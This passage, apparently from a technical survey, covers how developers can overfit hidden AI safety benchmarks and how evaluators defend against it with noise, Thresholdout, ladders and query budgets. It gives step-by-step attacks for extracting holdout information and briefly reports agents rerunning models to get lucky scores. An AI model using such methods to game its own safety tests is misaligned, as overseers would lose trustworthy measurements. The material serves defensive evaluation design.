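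Small gains are harder to recover. Suppose a developer finds five changes that each lower the true violation rate by 0.3 points. With a one-point step, none of them is likely to produce an update alone. A developer who keeps changes without confirmation may eventually see the combined gain, but one who discards every change that doesn't produce an update will probably lose all five. Allouah and Duchi note that larger margins can keep real improvements from being reported and increase the leaderboard's error.

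A lucky record also stays in place and can keep better models from being reported as improvements. Suppose a model with a true rate of 5% scores 4% on the 2,000 prompts. A later model with a true rate of 4.5% and independent errors has about a 13% chance of beating that score. With a one-point step, the later model would have to score below 3%, and its chance of doing so is less than 0.1%.

A model's randomness can also produce a lucky record, and agents have rerun the same model in the hope of a better score. The protocol in *VERSE* reduces this risk by rerunning any task whose outcome has changed and keeping the change only if it happens again.

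## Adding noise to the answers

Under every release rule described so far, a single test item can decide the answer when a model is close to the next grade, the pass mark or a new record. Attackers can exploit these sharp boundaries, but the evaluator can remove them by adding a random error to each score.

The table compares rounding with noise under the boosting attack, which combines random lists of yes-or-no answers by majority vote. One evaluator rounds scores to the nearest five points, and the attacker has made the random lists score close to a rounding boundary. The other evaluator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the same as for the error from five-point rounding.

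| Items in the holdout | Submissions for a ten-point gap, with rounding | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 530 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 3.3 million |

The attack relies on small chance differences between the scores of random lists. The standard deviation of these scores falls from 1.1 points with 2,000 items to 0.11 with 200,000. At a rounding boundary, even a tiny difference changes the rounded score, so the attacker can still tell which lists were lucky. Noise of a fixed size hides small differences better than large ones, so its advantage over rounding grows with the size of the holdout.

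### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, a standard from 2006 for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one person's data, makes this protection precise. Call two holdouts neighbours if they differ in one item. A release rule is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours S and S′, every strategy the developer might follow, and every set A of possible transcripts,

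Pr( transcript from S is in A ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( transcript from S′ is in A ) + δ

Pure differential privacy is the case δ = 0. Exact scores do not meet the definition, because swapping one prompt can change the reported number with certainty. Rounded scores also fail when the true score is near a rounding boundary. A common solution is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Swapping one of n items moves an average by at most 1/n, so noise of scale σ gives ε = 1/(σn). With 2,000 prompts and a scale of one percentage point, ε is 0.05, and swapping a prompt changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.05.

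A developer can't use such answers to fit the items. Suppose we replace one prompt with a new one from the population before testing starts. The developer's final model depends on the holdout only through the answers, so the probability of ending up with any particular model hardly changes. The removed prompt plays no part in development, so the model's expected violation rate on it is the true rate. When the prompt is in the holdout, the expected rate can differ from this by a factor of at most e^ε. The same argument applies to every prompt, so with a total ε of 0.05, a model with a true rate of 5% would have an expected holdout rate of at least 4.8%.

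*Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) sums up earlier work by saying that an analyst who works through a differentially private mechanism "cannot overfit to the dataset". The strength of this guarantee depends on ε, which adds up over successive answers. Dwork and colleagues show that if the whole transcript satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = τ, the next holdout score is off by τ or more with probability at most 6·exp(−τ²n).

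For 2,000 prompts and a margin of five points, that probability is 4%. If the evaluator adds Laplace noise with a scale of five points, each answer uses 0.01 of the total ε of 0.05, so the evaluator can give only five answers. Five pass-or-fail answers without noise would allow a margin of 4.3 points at the same confidence, so noise isn't worth adding for a holdout this small.

### From n queries to n²

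Noise works much better than rounding on large holdouts. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists the known error rates for both. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the largest error over k adaptive queries on a holdout of n examples is √(k/n) with rounded scores and k^(1/4)/√n with Gaussian noise. At a fixed error, the number of queries an evaluator can answer therefore grows in proportion to n with rounding and to n² with noise.

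The table shows how many items each method needs for an error of α. The example uses 10,000 queries and an error of five points. Because the formulas leave out constants and logarithms, the numbers are useful only for comparing the methods.

| Method | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New items for every query | k/α² | 4,000,000 |
| Rounded scores from one holdout | k/α² | 4,000,000 |
| Noisy scores from one holdout | √k/α² | 40,000 |
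| Noisy scores with reweighted items | √k/α + 1/α² | 2,400 |

*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last row and explains why the older noise method needs more items. Keeping the whole transcript at privacy level ε takes noise of about √k/(nε) per answer. To limit overfitting, neither ε nor the noise can exceed α. Together, these conditions require √k/α² items.

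Gribelyuk and colleagues' own method corrects for overfitting, which lets them use a much larger ε for the items behind the published answers. The evaluator splits the holdout into a chain of blocks and estimates a score from each block as a weighted average over its items. It compares neighbouring blocks' estimates with a noisy test and, when they disagree, adjusts the weights to bring them closer. The last block always keeps equal weights, and it takes part in so few corrections that it stays reliable. The developer sees only the first block's estimate, with noise added. Gribelyuk and colleagues checked their results in the proof language Lean, and the number of items the method uses nearly matches the known lower bounds. But the constants in the proof are so large that, for 100 queries and an error of five points, they lead to more than 40 trillion items in each of twelve blocks.

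When the developer sends queries in a few large batches, splitting the holdout and using a new part for each batch can work better than adding noise. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 400 attributes, splitting gave the lowest error when the analysis had two rounds, but Gaussian noise did better when it had 400.

### The limits on adaptive queries

Rounding alone cannot keep scores accurate for n² queries against every attacker, however the evaluator chooses the rounding steps. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that if a rule for releasing scores uses no randomness, some attacker can force an error of more than ten points within about n·log n queries.

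In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker lists every holdout the evaluator might have and considers a series of yes-or-no queries. The first query is "no" for the whole population, and each later one switches one more item to "yes". Most possible holdouts do not contain that item, so the evaluator's answer can change for only a few of them at each step. Some query in the series must therefore get a high answer on about half the possible holdouts and a low answer on the rest. Submitting that query rules out about half the list. After enough repetitions, the attacker knows the holdout and can submit a query that fits it perfectly.

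This attack requires unlimited computing power, because the attacker must simulate the evaluator on every possible holdout. Cohen and colleagues show that an evaluator facing developers with realistic computing power doesn't need true randomness. It can use cryptographic pseudorandom numbers generated from the holdout and still answer about n² queries.

Even with randomness, the hardness proofs mentioned earlier limit any evaluator with realistic computing power to about n² queries. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved the first such limit in 2014, and Ullman and Thomas Steinke later strengthened it. Their proofs assume that secure encryption exists. Each item in the population includes its own secret key, and the attacker, who knows all the keys, encrypts the query's value for each item with that item's key. The evaluator can decrypt the values only for items in the holdout, so its answers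 must depend on those items. With enough answers, the attacker can work out which items are in the holdout.

An evaluator with unlimited computing power could answer exponentially many queries if the range of possible items were not too large. One such method keeps an estimate of the whole population's distribution and updates it whenever a query exposes an error, which is hardly practical for text prompts. The hardness proofs limit what an evaluator can guarantee, but they assume an attacker who knows the population exactly and tries to break the test. An ordinary developer may do far less damage.

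### Thresholdout

Developers often ask whether a result they measured on their own data also holds on the holdout. Thresholdout, a procedure by Dwork and colleagues, counts such a question against the budget only when the result does not hold.

1. The evaluator fixes a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold.
2. The developer submits a model, and the evaluator computes its average score on the training set and on the holdout.
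3. The evaluator compares the difference between the two averages with the noisy threshold, after adding further noise of scale 4σ to the threshold for this query.
4. If the difference is within the threshold, the evaluator returns the training average.
5. Otherwise, the evaluator returns the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for T.
6. Once the budget is used up, the evaluator stops answering.

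When the two averages agree, the developer gets back a number they already had and learns only that the holdout average is close to it. The noise in the threshold prevents an attacker from searching for the exact point where the answer changes. Unlike SparseValidate, the procedure also gives the developer a corrected estimate when the averages disagree.

For a tolerance τ, Dwork and colleagues set T at three quarters of τ, which leaves an eighth of τ each for the noise and the holdout's error. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the true score, as long as the training average has been off by more than τ/2 on fewer than B queries. The number of items required grows with the logarithm of the number of queries m and, for large B, roughly with √B. The evaluator can therefore answer exponentially many queries, provided that fewer than about n² of them overfit.

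The constants in the theorem for Thresholdout are again large. With 100 queries, a budget of five corrections, a tolerance of ten points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 6.9 million items. Under the bound based on counting bits, an evaluator could give 100 exact scores with the same tolerance using about 55,000 items. By these formulas, Thresholdout needs fewer items than exact scoring only after about 13,000 queries.

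In a safety test, a practice set could replace the training set. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from any source, and that a one-sided version of the method can ignore errors in the harmless direction. With that version, the evaluator would correct the violation rate from the practice set only if it was too low.

### An experiment with no signal

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout using a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 items each. Every item had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

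Their simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label in both sets. The analyst kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard deviation from zero, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The classifier averaged more than 63% accuracy on the ordinary holdout.

This figure results from how the attributes were selected. About 504 of the 10,000 attributes meet both conditions by chance, so the analyst uses nearly all of them. Their holdout correlations average 1.53 standard deviations in the chosen direction. Adding up 500 such attributes gives an apparent accuracy of Φ(1.53 × √(500/10,000)), or 63.3%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

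When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points, because Thresholdout returned the training accuracy whenever it was within four points of the holdout accuracy.

In a second test, Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes weakly correlated with the label, so that a classifier using exactly those 20 would be about 61% accurate. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the noise did not hide the real signal.

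Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four points and a noise parameter of one point, both lower than the proof requires, and replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, so these results do not confirm the theorem's guarantee. With a threshold of four points and 10,000 queries, the theorem would require more than seven million holdout items even for a single correction. The experiment suggests that far fewer can be enough against an analyst who isn't trying to defeat the procedure.

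### The Shaky Ladder

Hardt applied the same kind of noise to the Ladder, which reports only clear improvements on the best score. In this version, called the Shaky Ladder, the evaluator adds noise to the new model's score and to the threshold before comparing them. If the score passes the threshold, the evaluator reports the model's holdout score with fresh noise added. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score it reported.

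Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leaderboard error is of order n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original Ladder. The exponent comes from balancing the error from noise against the error from overfitting. Noise that gives each record score a privacy level of ε is about 1/(εn) in size, and a new record must improve on the last by at least that much. This allows about εn records, and their combined overfitting error is about ε·√(εn). The two errors are equal when ε is n^(−0.6), which makes both n^(−0.4). At this rate, a precision of one point would take roughly 100,000 test items, instead of the Ladder's million.

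The bound is useless on small holdouts. For 2,000 prompts, 100 submissions and a failure probability of 5%, Hardt's formulas set the required improvement at 88 points. Hardt chose these settings to prove the theorem and warns that they may not suit practical use. In a simulation of the boosting attack, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the harm. That standard deviation is 0.3 points for a million items but 6.7 points for 2,000.

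Hardt calls a rule "faithful" if it announces nearly exact record scores. The lower bound of n^(−1/3) for faithful rules comes from turning a leaderboard into a tool for answering any query. Suppose the leaderboard error is about α.

1. To learn the average of some function, the attacker mixes it with a constant and lowers the constant step by step until the mixture sets a record. The announced score then reveals the average.
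2. Each query uses up at most 1.5α of the scale. Starting from a record of one half, the attacker can ask about 1/(3α) queries.
3. If the announced scores stay close to the holdout scores, a majority vote over k random functions produces an error of order √(k/n).
4. With k = 1/(3α), the leaderboard error α must be at least of order √(1/(αn)), which means at least n^(−1/3).

The Shaky Ladder adds enough noise to avoid this bound. Hardt also showed that any further improvement on the n^(−0.4) rate would require a better method for answering general queries, and Gribelyuk and colleagues have since found such a method. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its error is of order n^(−1/2) for up to about n queries. A method that scores every model accurately also gives the best score accurately, so this one beats the Shaky Ladder's rate for that many submissions.

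Allouah and Duchi designed a noisy ladder for benchmarks with several criteria and proved a guarantee for it, but they added no noise to the feedback in their main experiments on language model benchmarks.

### Scores from random subsamples

An evaluator can also add randomness by testing each submission on a random part of the holdout. Blanc proves in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) that this protects against overfitting as long as each answer has few possible values. If each of k queries uses w random items and has r possible answers, the holdout needs on the order of w·√(kr) items, compared with wk if every query used new items.

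This result combines bit counting with random noise. An answer reveals less about the holdout if it has few possible values, and if each item is unlikely to have affected it. Blanc bounds the mutual information between the holdout and all the answers by 4kw(r − 1)/n.

To report a violation rate, the evaluator can draw 200 of the 2,000 prompts at random for each submission, allowing repeats, and publish the share that produced violations. Each verdict counts as a separate yes-or-no answer based on one prompt. After 100 submissions there are 20,000 verdicts, so the mutual information is at most 40 nats and the expected overfitting gap is at most ten points. The corresponding bound was 13.2 points for 100 pass-or-fail answers, each as uncertain as a coin toss, although the developer learns much less from those answers.

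The subsampled score is less precise, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.49 at a true violation rate of 5%. But subsampling suits safety metrics because its error shrinks as the violation rate approaches zero, whereas Laplace noise of a fixed scale does not. The evaluator also runs only a tenth as many prompts per submission. The protection depends on the developer not knowing which prompts the evaluator drew.

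Subsampling does not generally provide strong differential privacy, so Blanc needed a different proof. The guarantee also limits the chance of a large error on a particular holdout, and the number of items required grows only slowly as the evaluator lowers that chance.

### What the noise costs

If the evaluator draws new noise for every answer, a developer can submit the same model repeatedly and average the results to remove most of the noise. With noise of five points, the average of 100 answers is off by about half a point. Averaging many subsampled scores recovers the holdout score in the same way. The guarantees account for this as long as every answer counts toward the total, so the evaluator has to stop answering when the total reaches its limit. Storing each answer and returning it for an identical model helps, but a developer can get new noise by making a trivial change to the model.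 Thresholdout and the Shaky Ladder are less vulnerable to averaging, since a repeated submission usually produces no new noisy score or uses up part of the limit.

Noise also makes the published safety figure inexact. Suppose the limit is a violation rate of 5%, a model's holdout rate is 4.5%, and the evaluator adds Laplace noise with a scale of one percentage point. The published rate will be above the limit 30% of the time. A model with a holdout rate of 5.5% will appear to meet the limit just as often. The evaluator can publish the noise scale next to the score, but outsiders can't check the score against the exact result unless the evaluator reveals that result, which would remove the protection the noise provides.

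Most of these guarantees assume independent items, and *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that much less is known about correlated data. Safety prompts may well be correlated, for example when several are rewordings of the same request. If a model passes or fails ten such prompts together, they act as one item with ten times the influence, and the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε).

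The order of answers can also matter. Only answers with pure differential privacy can be mixed freely with short answers, as described earlier. Answers with the weaker form, where δ is above zero, are safe only if they come first, because the weaker guarantee relies on the items being independent draws. Rogers and colleagues constructed a case in which a short answer followed by an answer with the weaker form reveals the entire holdout.

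## Reporting several safety criteria at once

The release rules described so far assume that each model has a single score. Safety evaluators usually measure several things, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests, deceives its users, or refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 as a coding agent, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than the earlier Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Which model is better depends on how much a user minds each kind of mistake.

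Some leaderboards let users decide how much weight to give each topic. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development, and the models' rankings varied by topic. Jung and colleagues built an interface that recomputes the ranking when a user changes the topics' weights.

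Allouah and Duchi study how such choices affect a hidden test set. Each model has a profile of d true scores, one per criterion, between 0 and 1, where lower is better. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user chooses d weights that add up to one. The evaluator has to estimate only the lowest weighted score among the models submitted so far. Both the model and the weights can depend on earlier answers. If the weights never change, Blum and Hardt's Ladder solves this problem, however many criteria go into the average.

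### Frontier capacity

A model that sets no record under one weighting of the criteria may set one under another. Allouah and Duchi illustrate this with three profiles on two criteria, which could be harmful compliance and over-refusal.

| Submission | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Score with equal weights | Score if only over-refusal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
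| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

With equal weights, the second model beats the first by ten points. The third sets no record with these weights, so the Ladder would reveal nothing about it. But for a user who cares only about over-refusal, the third model beats the second by 30 points.

The frontier capacity for a margin γ is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new profile beats all earlier ones by at least γ under some permitted weighting. With a single criterion, each new profile must score at least γ higher on a scale from 0 to 1, so a sequence has at most 1/γ + 1 profiles. If users can look at only one of d criteria at a time, the limit is about d/γ + 1.

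If users can mix the criteria freely, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, d. Allouah and Duchi prove this by placing profiles on a bowl-shaped surface. A flat sheet can touch the bowl from below at any point and stay below all the others. The sheet's tilt represents a set of weights, and the point it touches has the best score under those weights. As d grows, the surface has room for exponentially more points that are far enough apart.

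One construction for 36 criteria has 4,096 profiles, each of which beats all earlier ones by at least 1/48, or about two points, under its own weighting of the criteria. With the same margin, a single criterion allows at most 49 profiles, and 36 criteria viewed one at a time allow at most 1,729.

### From log k to √k

Allouah and Duchi then consider how many test items the evaluator needs for k submissions at a fixed accuracy and failure probability. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of items grows as log k, the same rate as for systems fixed in advance. When the number of criteria is at least some constant multiple of log k, the number of items grows as √k, the same rate as for k arbitrary adaptive queries. Between these two cases, it rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from a hundred submissions to a million triples log k but multiplies √k by 100.

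The theorem does not specify its constants, so it does not show whether the 12 hazards in the AILuminate benchmark count as few or many. Allouah and Duchi also simulated 4,096 submissions to a holdout of 2,000 items. With 36 criteria (three times the base-2 logarithm of 4,096), every submission could rank first under some weighting. The resulting error was more than four times that of a leaderboard with fixed weights.

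Allouah and Duchi prove that √k items are necessary by showing how an attacker could use the leaderboard to answer arbitrary queries. Hardt made a similar argument for a single score.

1. The attacker chooses a long sequence of profiles in advance, along with the weights under which each one beats all earlier ones by γ.
2. To learn the population average of some function, the attacker submits a model with the next profile in the sequence and shifts all its scores by a small amount that depends on the function.
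3. The attacker requests the matching weights. The shift is too small to cancel the margin, so the new model is the best so far and the evaluator has to report its score accurately.
4. The attacker subtracts the known part of the score and rescales the rest. If the evaluator's answer is within ε of the truth, the recovered average, on a scale from −1 to 1, is within 4ε/γ.

An accurate leaderboard can therefore answer as many adaptive queries as its frontier capacity allows, up to k. Earlier work showed that m such queries require on the order of √m items. The Ladder's protection fails here because every submission sets a record under the requested weights, so the evaluator must give a new number each time.

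Naming the best model without giving its score does not avoid this problem. The attacker can submit pairs of models with the same profile, where one model's shift depends on the unknown average and the other's on a known threshold. The attacker learns from which model is named best whether the average is above or below the threshold, and can then find the average by binary search.

Restricting users to one criterion at a time helps much more. The part of the lower bound that comes from adaptive queries then reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

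### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also designed a release rule, the Frontier Ladder, whose cost roughly matches the lower bound.

1. The evaluator keeps a list of profiles, starting with the worst possible one.
2. For each new model, the evaluator finds the permitted weighting under which it improves most on the list.
3. The evaluator compares that improvement with a threshold, using noise to hide the influence of any single item.
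4. If the improvement is large enough, the evaluator adds noise to the model's profile and puts it on the list.
5. The evaluator answers each request with the best weighted score on the list.

The second step has to consider every permitted weighting, not only the one the user has just requested. Suppose the list contains a model with scores (0, 1), where lower is better, and a new model has scores (1, 0). The new model looks useless if the user has asked only about the first criterion, but it would be the best possible model for a later user who asks only about the second.

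Frontier capacity limits how many profiles can join the list, and the number of items the rule needs grows roughly with the square root of that limit. The evaluator can publish the whole list with a guarantee of the same order. Users can then try any weighting without sending another query.

With many criteria, the upper bound that Allouah and Duchi prove on the number of profiles may be too high to help. For 12 criteria and a target error of five points, it is 801¹², or about 7 × 10³⁴, so the number of submissions would be the only real limit. In such cases, they suggest ignoring the geometry and answering each request directly with added noise, which requires on the order of √k items. They leave open whether a simpler rule could work with test sets of realistic size.

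### Attacks on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the effect of richer feedback by attacking four language model benchmarks with the random routers described earlier, which split the prompts between two strong models. They chose pairs of models that tended to fail on different prompts. The benchmarks publish a score for every item, so Allouah and Duchi could compute each router's results without running any model.

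They split the remaining items into a part that the attacker queried repeatedly and a held-out part. They submitted the same routers in the same order under two feedback conditions. In one, as before, the evaluator released only record averages. In the other, the evaluator released a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. In both conditions, the final router was again a majority vote over selected routers.

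The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. In each cell of the table, the first number is for task profiles and the second for average records.

| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Random routers that received feedback | Score gap, in points | False winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,018 / 2.2 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 529 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
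| HELM Lite | 10 | 12,964 / 0.01 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,787 / 1.8 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |
| Average | | | 8.4 / 4.1 | 95% / 49% |

The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published average and the best average on the held-out items. The table gives its 90th percentile over 250 trials. As before, false winners are final routers that came first only on the reused items. No final router came first on the held-out items in any trial.

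The number of routers that received feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Lite, random routers almost never set a record for the average score, but about 40% of them had a profile that no earlier submission matched or beat on every task. Some of the gap in both conditions is sampling error, especially on LiveBench, where the reused part had only 204 items. But both conditions used the same routers and the same items, so the additional gap with task profiles comes from the richer feedback.

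Requiring a minimum improvement helped less when the evaluator released profiles. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a point under some weighting cut the share of false winners from 93% to 67%. The same margin had cut it from 56% to 8% for average records.

These results show that an attacker can exploit category scores, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary development. Most developers do not submit thousands of random routers, and their models may differ too little for many of them to score best in a category. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check on fresh data whether the gains were real.

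### The cost of a breakdown in bits

The description-length bound counts each pass-or-fail verdict as one bit. Suppose an evaluator judges every response to the 2,000 prompts on ten criteria and reports a separate pass or fail on each criterion. Dwork and colleagues show that bits add up across answers, so a hundred reports with one verdict each take 100 bits, and a hundred with ten verdicts each take 1,000.

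The table gives the margin of error at 95% confidence for the next model's score on any one criterion.

| What the evaluator reports for 100 submissions | Bits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 100 | 13.5 points |
| Ten verdicts, one per criterion | 1,000 | 41.7 points |
| A pass, or the name of the worst failing criterion | 346 | 24.7 points |
| One overall verdict, plus ten separate verdicts for five submissions | 150 | 16.4 points |
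| The same, with at most five overall passes | 76 | 11.9 points |
| One overall verdict with at most five passes, plus at most five alarms that each name a criterion | 69 | 11.4 points |

Ten verdicts usually carry less than ten bits of information, because a model may be far from the pass mark on most criteria. If one verdict is as uncertain as a coin toss and the other nine are each 95% predictable, a report carries at most 3.6 bits on average. As with a single verdict, this limit on information limits the average gap but doesn't rule out a large gap on a particular holdout.

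### Finding out which hazard got worse

Reporting only a fixed average releases the least feedback, but it can hide a serious failure. If a change lowers nine violation rates from 5% to 4% and raises the rate for self-harm from 5% to 12%, the average falls to 4.8% and the model appears safer. Something similar can happen in real tests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like earlier models overall, but some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse.

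The evaluator can prevent such trade-offs by passing a model only if it meets the mark on every criterion. A good score on one hazard then can't make up for a bad one on another, and the evaluator still reveals only a single bit. However, the developer of a failed model still doesn't know what to fix.

Separate holdouts allow the evaluator to report on every criterion each time. With 2,000 different prompts for each of ten criteria, a hundred full reports still contain 1,000 bits, but each holdout accounts for only 100 of them. If the items in the other nine holdouts are fixed, only the 100 verdicts from the tenth can vary with its items, so its margin is 13.5 points instead of 41.7. This works only if the evaluator draws the ten holdouts independently. Reporting an average score across all ten would also add that score's bits to every holdout's count.

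However, the evaluator then needs 20,000 prompts. Dividing the original 2,000 among ten criteria leaves 200 for each and gives a margin of about 43 points, which is no improvement. Even without leakage, the standard error for each criterion would be about three times as large as with all 2,000.

An evaluator who can't add more prompts can release category results rarely. Letting the developer request a breakdown for five of 100 submissions reveals 50 bits, but the developer won't notice a hazard getting worse until the next request. Alarms avoid this delay, because the evaluator checks every criterion each time and names one only when its rate has clearly risen. They would still miss small setbacks. In Anthropic's tests, for instance, Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests made in a single message a little worse than other recent Claude models did, and an alarm set for large changes might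 miss a difference like that.

A practice set can provide the detail that the hidden test withholds. MLCommons designed the practice and official prompts of AILuminate to be statistically equivalent in how they cover the hazards, so a developer can check the practice results for a worsening category as often as necessary. These results become less reliable as the developer tunes the model to the practice prompts, so the hidden test still needs an alarm for each hazard.

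## Setting a query budget and keeping account of it

An evaluator who knows the size of the holdout and the largest acceptable error can work out how many answers to give before giving the first one. The calculation takes the margin formula, which comes from counting transcripts, and solves it for the number of answers. If each answer carries b bits and the tolerance is τ, the number k of earlier answers can be at most

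k ≤ ( 2nτ² − ln(2/δ) ) / ( b·ln 2 )

The first term in the numerator grows with the size of the holdout. The second accounts for ordinary sampling error, which is present even before the developer has learned anything. For 2,000 prompts, a tolerance of five points and δ = 5%, the two terms are 10 and 3.7, and the formula gives a budget of 9.1 bits. That is enough for nine pass-or-fail answers but not for one exact score, which uses 11 bits.

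| Tolerance | Bits available with 2,000 prompts | Pass-or-fail answers | Whole-percentage scores | Exact scores | Prompts needed for 100 pass-or-fail answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40,600 |
| 5 points | 9.1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 14,600 |
| 7.5 points | 27.1 | 27 | 4 | 2 | 6,500 |
| 10 points | 52.4 | 52 | 7 | 4 | 3,700 |

The budget depends on the square of the tolerance, and doubling the tolerance from five points to ten raises the budget almost sixfold. At a tolerance of three points the budget is zero, because the margin of error is slightly wider than that even for a model developed without using the holdout.

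Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this calculation into a tool for continuous integration, the practice of automatically testing every change to a program. The tool calculates how many labelled items a team needs, tests each new model, and returns pass or fail. For 32 uses of one test set, a margin of five points and a failure probability of one in 10,000, a one-sided version of the formula requires 6,279 items. Using a separate test set for each of the 32 models would require about 81,000 in total. Reducing the margin to one point raises the requirement for the reused set to 156,955.

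Renggli and colleagues judged from their users that 30,000 to 60,000 labels would be reasonable for a month's 32 evaluations, since two to four engineers could supply them in a day at two seconds per label. Safety prompts would probably take more work, because someone has to write each one and a person or an automated grader has to judge every model's response to it.

### Fewer detailed answers or more coarse ones

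The same 9.1 bits go much further under some release rules than others.

| What the evaluator reports | Answers within 9.1 bits |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 |
| Score rounded to a whole percentage | 1 |
| One of five grades | 3 |
| Pass or fail | 9 |
| Pass or fail, stopping after the third pass | 14 |
| Pass or fail, stopping after the second pass | 32 |
| Pass or fail, stopping after the first pass | 549 |

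The count in the last row is right, although it looks too generous. A developer who has only ever heard "fail" knows only how many times that has happened, so there are only about as many possible histories as queries. Renggli and colleagues' tool offers this rule as a setting. The developer gets every result until the first pass, and then the team has to supply a new test set. By the count used here, 32 uses would need about 2,540 items under that setting instead of 6,279.

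Stopping at the first pass suits a single release decision, but it works poorly for a team that will keep updating a model after release, because each accepted version uses up a whole test.

Detailed scores make more sense when submissions are few and expensive, for example when each one is a full training run. With a tolerance of ten points, the evaluator could give 52 pass-or-fail verdicts, or four exact scores and eight verdicts. The developer can also get a detailed score in steps. Seven verdicts on the same model, each with a different pass mark, are enough to locate its score to the nearest percentage point by repeated halving. This uses about as much of the budget as asking for the rounded score directly, but a developer who learns early that the model is nowhere near acceptable can stop and save the remaining queries.

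### Why the cap is conservative

The limit of nine answers holds against any strategy. The vote of coin-tossing classifiers, which exploits one-bit answers efficiently, would need about 50 answers to produce a five-point gap on 2,000 yes-or-no items. Developers who are only trying to improve a model should do less damage than that.

The formula also covers scores near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. If the evaluator only needs to know that a model with a holdout violation rate of 5% has a true rate below 10%, the binomial version of the bound permits 42 earlier pass-or-fail answers instead of nine. The formula also counts a full bit for every verdict, even one that everyone could have guessed.

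After the tenth answer, the evaluator can no longer vouch for the scores by arithmetic alone. The scores may still be accurate, but further use has to rest on other evidence, such as a check against fresh items.

### Keeping the account

The evaluator needs a record of every release, not just a count of submissions. FDA guidance offers a precedent by recommending that makers of software for marking suspected disease in scans supply a history of how they gathered and used their test databases.

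Here is an invented account for a holdout of 14,600 prompts with a budget of 100 bits.

| Who asked | Model | What the evaluator released | Who saw it | Bits spent | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | A1 | Fail | Teams A and B | 1 | 99 |
| Team A | A2 | Fail (the run crashed) | Teams A and B | 1 | 98 |
| Team B | B1 | Pass | Teams A and B | 1 | 97 |
| Team B | B1 | Score to a whole percentage | Teams A and B | 6.7 | 90.3 |
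| Press office | B1 | Exact score | Everyone | 13.8 | 76.5 |

A single budget can cover different kinds of answer, because their bits can be summed even when the developer chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. Only the total number of bits has to be fixed at the start.

The evaluator has to decide who receives what information based only on requests and earlier answers, never on results it hasn't released. If it volunteers an exact score only when a result looks surprising, its silence at other times also reveals something about the results, and the account doesn't record that.

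Only results that reach the developers count against the query budget. In another setting of Renggli and colleagues' tool, the system accepts every model and sends the verdict to an e-mail address that the developers cannot read. The required sample size then grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, as it does for models fixed in advance. This holds only if the developers see none of the results until the test set is retired.

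### Several teams and several accounts

Ten teams can have separate query budgets if they exchange no information, but they need to share one budget if they pool their results. In the earlier example with 2,000 prompts and a five-point tolerance, suppose the evaluator wants to vouch for a final model from each team. If the teams exchange nothing, each can have five pass-or-fail answers, or 50 in all. If they pool their results, they can have only five in total, because every final model may then depend on every answer.

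A cap on each team's queries does not limit what a team can learn about the test set, because teams also see each other's results on public leaderboards and in discussion forums. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report a median of 1,400 forum messages per featured Kaggle competition in one year. They value this openness because it helps others reproduce results.

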